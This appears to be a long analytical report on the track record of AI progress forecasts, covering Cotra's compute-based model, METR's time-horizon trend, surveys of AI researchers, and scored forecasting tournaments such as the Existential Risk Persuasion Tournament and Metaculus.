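The 2050 date can't be tested yet, but some of the inputs can. Astral Codex Ten relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of those inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's growth rates for spending and for computation per dollar were fairly close, though she didn't account for developers also running their training jobs for longer. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI's figure was a factor of 3.

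Over five years, Cotra's figure for algorithms, 1.3-fold growth a year, compounds to 3.7-fold, while the later figure of 3-fold a year compounds to 243-fold. This one input therefore made the forecast of effective computation 65 times too low. Epoch AI also found that physical computation was growing 3.6-fold a year. Combined with that growth, Cotra's figure gives a 2,200-fold increase in effective computation over five years, and the later figure gives about 147,000-fold.

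Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 by Hernandez and Brown, who trained each network until it matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation to do so. The computation needed fell by half about every 16 months, or by a factor of 1.7 a year.

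Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. The argument was sensible, but she should have adjusted toward faster progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier is easy, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute.

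| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 1.7 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's comparison | 3 | 243 |

Cotra's adjustment therefore accounts for a factor of about 3.6 in the final error, and her choice of data for the other 18.

### One bad input or a bad model?

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. It points out that Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of about 2030. But Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation needed for full automation about 5,000-fold. The new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to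 late 2034.

Changing only the computation needed, while keeping all of Cotra's growth rates, can also give a median near 2030. Since several different corrections lead to the date that many forecasters now favour, we can't tell from the date alone which input was wrong.

Some critics think the whole structure is at fault. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the anchors had no reliable connection to what an AI system would need, and that some new method would make the calculation obsolete before the forecast date. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But if one guess bears no relation to the truth, the product is unreliable however good the other four are. Averaging the anchors doesn't solve this, because averaging cancels noise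 only when all the estimates are of the same quantity. It is hard to see why the computation a developer needs should depend on the computation done by nematode worms, which makes up nearly all of the evolution anchor.

The critics also point to a change in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This improved performance by using more computation after training, which Cotra's model had no term for.

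Astral Codex Ten replies that progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable, and that the 2024 change is small on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. It adds that keeping only the most plausible brain-based anchor barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This defends the date better than the method, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that the cancelling may have been luck.

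Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made the more practical criticism that Cotra's model was too confident because she had entered important trends as single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. If she had entered a range of 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic progress, he argued, she would have seen from the resulting 65-fold spread which input needed more research.

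### Computation per dollar

Hardware prices ought to be easier to forecast than algorithms, because chips have published speeds and rental prices. Cotra's growth rate was about right, but her starting point was not. In a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar quotes three corrections that Cotra made in 2022:

- Her reference chip dated from 2018, and its successor delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
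- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used.
- Developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, up from a third.

Together these come to a factor of between 6 and 14, but an error of that size has a limited effect on the forecast date. With effective computation growing 4.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the starting level shifts the date by a year and a half, however long the forecast runs, whereas the effect of an error in the growth rate increases every year.

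Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament answered a similar question about prices, two years after Cotra and for a slightly earlier date, but their forecast was less accurate than Cotra's. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the best chips delivered about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, which means both forecasts were too pessimistic. Hadshar quotes a summary from one of the tournament's teams, which says that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied only on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question cited, and so predicted that computation would cost more than it already did on existing chips.

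The same tournament asked how much the largest training run would cost. One team's median forecast for 2024 was $25 million, partly because costs seemed to have levelled off. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, had cost about $50 million. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 looks too high, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released that year, cost about $400 million.

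These differences greatly change the forecast. Cotra's inputs gave a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050. When Hadshar substituted the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

### The inputs in late 2026

Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth, but the actual figure was about sixfold.

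Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, largely because of newer chips. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that the total across all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow. Both figures cover the whole industry, so they can't simply replace Cotra's input for the largest training run.

Algorithmic progress remains the most uncertain input. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Sixfold annual gains compound to 7,776-fold over five years, 32 times the gain from tripling each year. If their estimate is right, Cotra's error was even larger than the retrospectives found.

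Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to take the higher figure seriously in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 10²³ in 2020, so the increase over six years was less than a thousandfold, or less than about 3.2-fold a year. Outsiders who overestimate the computation used to train a model will usually underestimate how much algorithms contributed to its capabilities.

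Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. The factors in Cotra's product are therefore not independent. A shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and a model that extends each trend separately would leave out this effect.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasts like Cotra's depend on a guess about how much computation is enough. METR avoids that guess by measuring what AI systems can do. Its "time horizon" for a model is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

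METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

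where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, and says little about how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

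*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found that the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. The last column below extends each trend to the end of 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

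| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 40 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 110 hours |

All three rows show trend extrapolations from much the same data, but the highest figure is more than five times the lowest. Forecasters who use a trend still have to judge which part of it to extend.

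On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of AI time horizons on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40. She started from the long-run trend and raised the result a little in case progress had sped up. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The uncertainty was large, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, close to the fastest trend in the table.

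By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so Cotra's original median was already too long to measure reliably. METR added much longer tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

A related forecast, for tasks that models complete without writing out any reasoning, failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 2026 horizon on the same task set at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

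Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but by then it was only a little over two. Progress that year was faster than the long-run trend, but there was no jump like the one those arguments suggested.

### How solid is the measurement?

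The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the results.

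Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not be equally hard at every length, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025, so some of the speed-up in that period may have come from crossing this easy range. The easy range can't explain why the horizon still doubled about every 113 days over the next nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

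The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the rest would take. Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra points out that a month of programming can usually be divided among several people working at once, while an hour of debugging cannot. If an AI system can reliably do two-week pieces and also divide up the work, its time horizon could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

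### When trends beat judgement, and how they break

Trends did best compared with judgment when forecasters overrode them for weak reasons. The 2022 forecasters thought spending on training had levelled off, and Cotra lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress because of a plausible argument with no data behind it. The unadjusted trend would have been closer in both cases. Following a trend also guards against excitement, as the eight-hour possibility for 2025 shows.

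Forecasts based on judgement rather than a trend have a mixed record. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark but far too low on the revenue of leading AI companies, which reached about $30.5 billion against her forecast of about $17 billion. She also made ten forecasts about particular tasks for 2026. Reviewing them that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but no AI system was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Adjusting all her forecasts towards faster progress would have improved some and made others worse.

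Extrapolating the most recent trend is unreliable. It would have worked for time horizons in early 2026 but overshot badly for chip sales after 2023. Asking what is causing the growth and whether that can continue helps more. For example, training models to reason used a small share of developers' computation at first. The amount it used could grow much faster than the total, but only until it made up a large part of that total.

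A trend can also steepen if AI speeds up the research behind it, and METR judged that this was probably happening at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, but this is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, the old trend is still a decent guide, but at 3 times it is out of date within months. Time-horizon measurements already affect forecasts of other milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), one forecaster moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because of new time-horizon data.

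A trend can continue but stop tracking what people care about, and this is the hardest failure to notice. METR (2026) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and estimated one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

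Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on research work inside two AI companies, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained with clear instructions, while real research is messier. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or a little under two years at 131 days each, and forecasters could add that delay to their estimates. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, though four months is a short record.

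## Surveys of AI researchers about milestones

Another way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone is to survey many researchers and combine their answers. Surveys include people who would never publish a prediction, which avoids some of the bias in the old archives, and everyone answers the same questions.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 for the 100 most-cited AI authors. The overall median was earlier largely because people from conferences on human-level AI supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Of those invited from these conferences, 65% took part, compared with 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom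 also left out anyone who answered "never". For the date with a 90% chance, 16.5% gave that answer, so the reported median of 2075 is too early to represent all respondents.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, wanted the opinions of ordinary researchers, so she and her colleagues emailed surveys to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the next two.

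| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were still to come. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report for policymakers, still used the 2023 results as the latest from a large survey.

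The 2016 questionnaire had 32 milestones, ranging from beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw only a few, so some milestones got as few as 24 answers, though by 2023 each got about 250. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any lab wanted to.

For each milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. This can be later than most people's own 50% date. If a fifth of respondents say "never", for example, the average reaches 50% only when the others average 62.5%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How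 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

### A good total made of large errors

In 2016 the combined forecast gave even odds that AI would translate as well as an amateur by 2024, write a good high-school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and write a bestseller by 2049. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years.

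Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts in February 2023. The probabilities implied by the experts' median answers added up to about 9 milestones met by that date, and Levermore judged that AI had met 10. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if the experts had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.27) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so as a group they had the overall pace about right.

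They did much less well on individual milestones. Eight had a median date that had already passed, and AI had met only four of those. The total came out right because AI had also met six milestones that the experts did not expect until 2026. Two of the early ones and two of the late ones show the size of the errors:

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | By February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
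| Write simple programs in Python | 3, 10, 20 | Met, about 5 years early |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 5, 10, 20 | Met, about 4 years early |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2, 5.5, 10 | Not met |

Planned Obsolescence reports that language and programming advanced faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The survey would have helped a funder estimate how much progress to expect overall, but would have misled one choosing between a robotics project and a language project.

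The experts scored 0.21, barely better than the 0.216 they would have scored by spreading their own total of 9 evenly, giving every milestone a 28% chance. Levermore thinks that rounding the probabilities made the experts' score 5–10% worse than it should have been, so their lead may really be slightly larger. Their ordering did contain some information, since half of the milestones that were due had arrived, compared with a quarter of the rest. But they lost most of that advantage by giving only about a 10% chance to milestones that then happened.

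Levermore's count also depends partly on judgment. Asterisk graded the same list at about the same time and counted the high-school essay milestone as met, while Levermore did not. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15.

The 2016 respondents made a much larger error about mathematics. They expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

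### Forecasting what had already happened

When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the errors no longer cancelled out. Asterisk counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the new respondents expected and none that it reached later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that early.

AI had already met three of the nine milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. By 2021, AI could also sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple Python programs, but respondents expected both in 2025.

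Grace had kept these milestones so that the two surveys would match, and some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That excuse doesn't work for five others, which Asterisk's judges thought ChatGPT met when it came out a few months later. The median forecasts for these were:

- 4 years for answering simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access
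- 5 years for doing the same with open-ended factual questions
- 5 years for learning to sort very long lists
- 9 years for explaining a computer's moves in a game
- 10 years for giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer

The right answer to all five was zero, since "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to do the work. Respondents also predicted the order poorly, and Asterisk puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. As in 2016, they expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still hadn't.

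To explain why a similar group did so much worse, Asterisk suggests that people answer with a waiting time that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever year it is. Someone who always says "ten years" for moderately hard tasks would have given dates six years later in the second survey, while someone with a fixed date in mind would have given the same date. The median milestone moved three years later. On this view, the good total in 2016 was partly luck, because typical waiting times happened to suit the next few years.

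Respondents had good reason to move their laundry forecast later, since robots had made slow progress with it. But they also moved their poker forecast back by eight years after a program had already won, which can't be explained as a sensible correction.

### Two wordings, two dates

AI Impacts asked about the timing of milestones in two ways. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Anyone with a definite forecast should give matching answers to both questions.

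AI researchers' forecasts differed depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. In 2016, those asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task gave a date 40 years away. Those asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years said 30%. In 2023, asking for a year produced a date 17 years away, while asking for a probability produced a date 34 years away. The gap is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore checked ten of them and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

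Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which question wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they average the two. That choice affects how accurate the experts appear. The 2016 respondents' combined forecast for when AI could write a high-school essay was 2026. Asterisk praised them for predicting 2023, the year it judged that AI could do this, but that date comes only from the respondents who had to name a year.

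Changing the subject of the question had an even larger effect. Some respondents forecast when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
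| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers' forecasts for occupations are much later than their forecasts for tasks. They should be no later, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note that the question about occupations came at the end of a sequence. Respondents had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. After that, it is easy to think of jobs that won't be automated for a century. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it is hard to see how that could explain a 69-year gap.

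Grace and her colleagues also used the 2023 survey to estimate in a third way when AI would reach human-level performance. They asked respondents how far their own research area had come towards that level since they joined it, then calculated how long the rest would take if progress continued at the rate each respondent reported. The median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the one about occupations.

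### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for AI to be able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Predictions for the 32 narrow milestones changed much less. Respondents moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

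ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the 13-year shift in forecasts seems to reflect a real change of opinion. The wording stayed the same, and although the 2023 sample was much broader, researchers who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The shift was also in the right direction, given what AI has done since in mathematics and programming. But it was smaller than the 17-year difference that question wording made in 2023, so the surveys are better evidence that researchers had become more impressed with AI than they are for any particular date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that opinion in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has kept moving the same way.

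### Is there a forecast behind the answer?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked some of the 2016 AI Impacts respondents again, which helps show whether individuals' forecasts are stable. Their combined date for machines matching humans at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The AI Impacts surveys can't show whether individuals' forecasts are stable, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016.

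Other signs suggest that many respondents made up their answers on the spot. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told them to expect about 15 minutes of questions and to give their "current best guesses". In 2023, only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about when milestones would be reached gave a milestone a lower chance of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

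Most respondents probably had a general impression, such as "AI is improving quickly, but this sounds hard", and had to turn it into a number. That impression can be sensible and fairly stable even if the number isn't. This would explain why the survey forecasts were good on the overall pace in 2016 but bad on which tasks would come first.

Defenders of the surveys point to their size, since averaging many noisy guesses can give an accurate result. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person, and the wording effects and the 2022 mistakes were shared. The 2,778 replies let AI Impacts estimate quite precisely how published researchers would answer, but that precision doesn't make the researchers' forecasts accurate.

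The low response rates seem to be a smaller problem. The share of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among those who did not respond. This could matter because people at AI companies can see their companies' models before outsiders do. But Grace and her colleagues found that most such traits had no significant link to the dates respondents gave.

The spread of answers is more useful than the average. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia put human-level AI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. Seniority and citations made no noticeable difference. Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023, only 10% thought their own date differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's. A government that consults three eminent researchers could therefore get almost any date, depending on whom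 it picks, and each researcher may sincerely present their own date as the view of the field.

The best defence of the researchers is that a survey reply is not a considered forecast. Someone who spent an afternoon on the poker question would have found Pluribus. AI Impacts paid people in 2023 for taking part but not for accuracy, and respondents didn't have to give reasons or answer objections, unlike participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament. *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Grace herself has called such guesses only weak evidence. The surveys therefore can't show how well AI researchers would forecast if they worked at it, but they do show what a manager is likely to get by asking an expert in a meeting how long something will take. Many feasibility judgements are made that way.

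## Forecasting tournaments and panels with scored answers

Forecasters competing for a prize have more reason than survey respondents to check what AI can already do. Tournament organisers fix the wording and deadline of each question in advance and score the answers once they know the outcome. Since 2019, several tournaments and panels have covered AI. Participants have usually underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but they have also overestimated progress on other measures.

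### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasting the best scores on several benchmarks. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions. The best system at the time could solve 6.9% of them. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 50% for 2025. Google's Minerva model solved 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

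The MATH error looked larger because Google happened to publish Minerva just before the deadline. The best published score until then was still 6.9%, so if Google had waited a week, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the journalist Kelsey Piper and her co-authors concluded in a 2023 review that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised AI researchers, superforecasters and most other people.

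### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the compute-price forecasts that Hadshar compared with Cotra's. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table gives the chances they had assigned to what AI achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

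| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages are less bad than they look. A benchmark score can take many values, so each percentage must be the probability forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 50%, because AI should do better than their median forecast half the time.

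Still, all eight figures are below 50%. If the four outcomes were independent and the forecasts calibrated, the chance of all four occurring would be at most 3.6% using the experts' highest figure (0.435⁴), and about 0.2% using the superforecasters' highest. But the outcomes were not independent, because a general improvement in language models raised all the scores together, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

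Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology when they forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

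The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on every row of both tables, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

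Individual participants did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for scores on the MATH benchmark. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat predicting no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

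The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-term views deserve more trust, but participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

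### Metaculus: benchmarks up, other measures down

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the site, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the site's combined forecasts had no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as they had in the 2016 survey of researchers. The forecasts underestimated benchmark scores, and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published in various parts of machine learning. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

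Prieto doubts that the measures other than tests were good enough to show that AI does better on tests than in the world. One computing question was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or soon after.

About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, which is a low standard. The average log score was 0.70 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for questions of the same type across the whole site. Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those under a year ahead. Accuracy also did not improve when more people answered a question, though every question had at least 25 forecasters. None of the biggest misses came from a paper published just before the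 deadline, as the MATH result did.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents do not represent AI researchers as a whole. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is the record score after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

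| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

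This record is much better than the tournament's, presumably partly because the group was more optimistic about AI than most people are. But within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

The largest miss, on Cybench, came partly from a wrong baseline. The organisers admit in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* that they told respondents the record was 35%, not knowing that another model had already scored 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to the correct baseline gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two more causes. Some respondents thought the benchmark sounded hard and did not extend its trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

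An outdated starting figure also affected the forecast of AI revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

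Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but three related events are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

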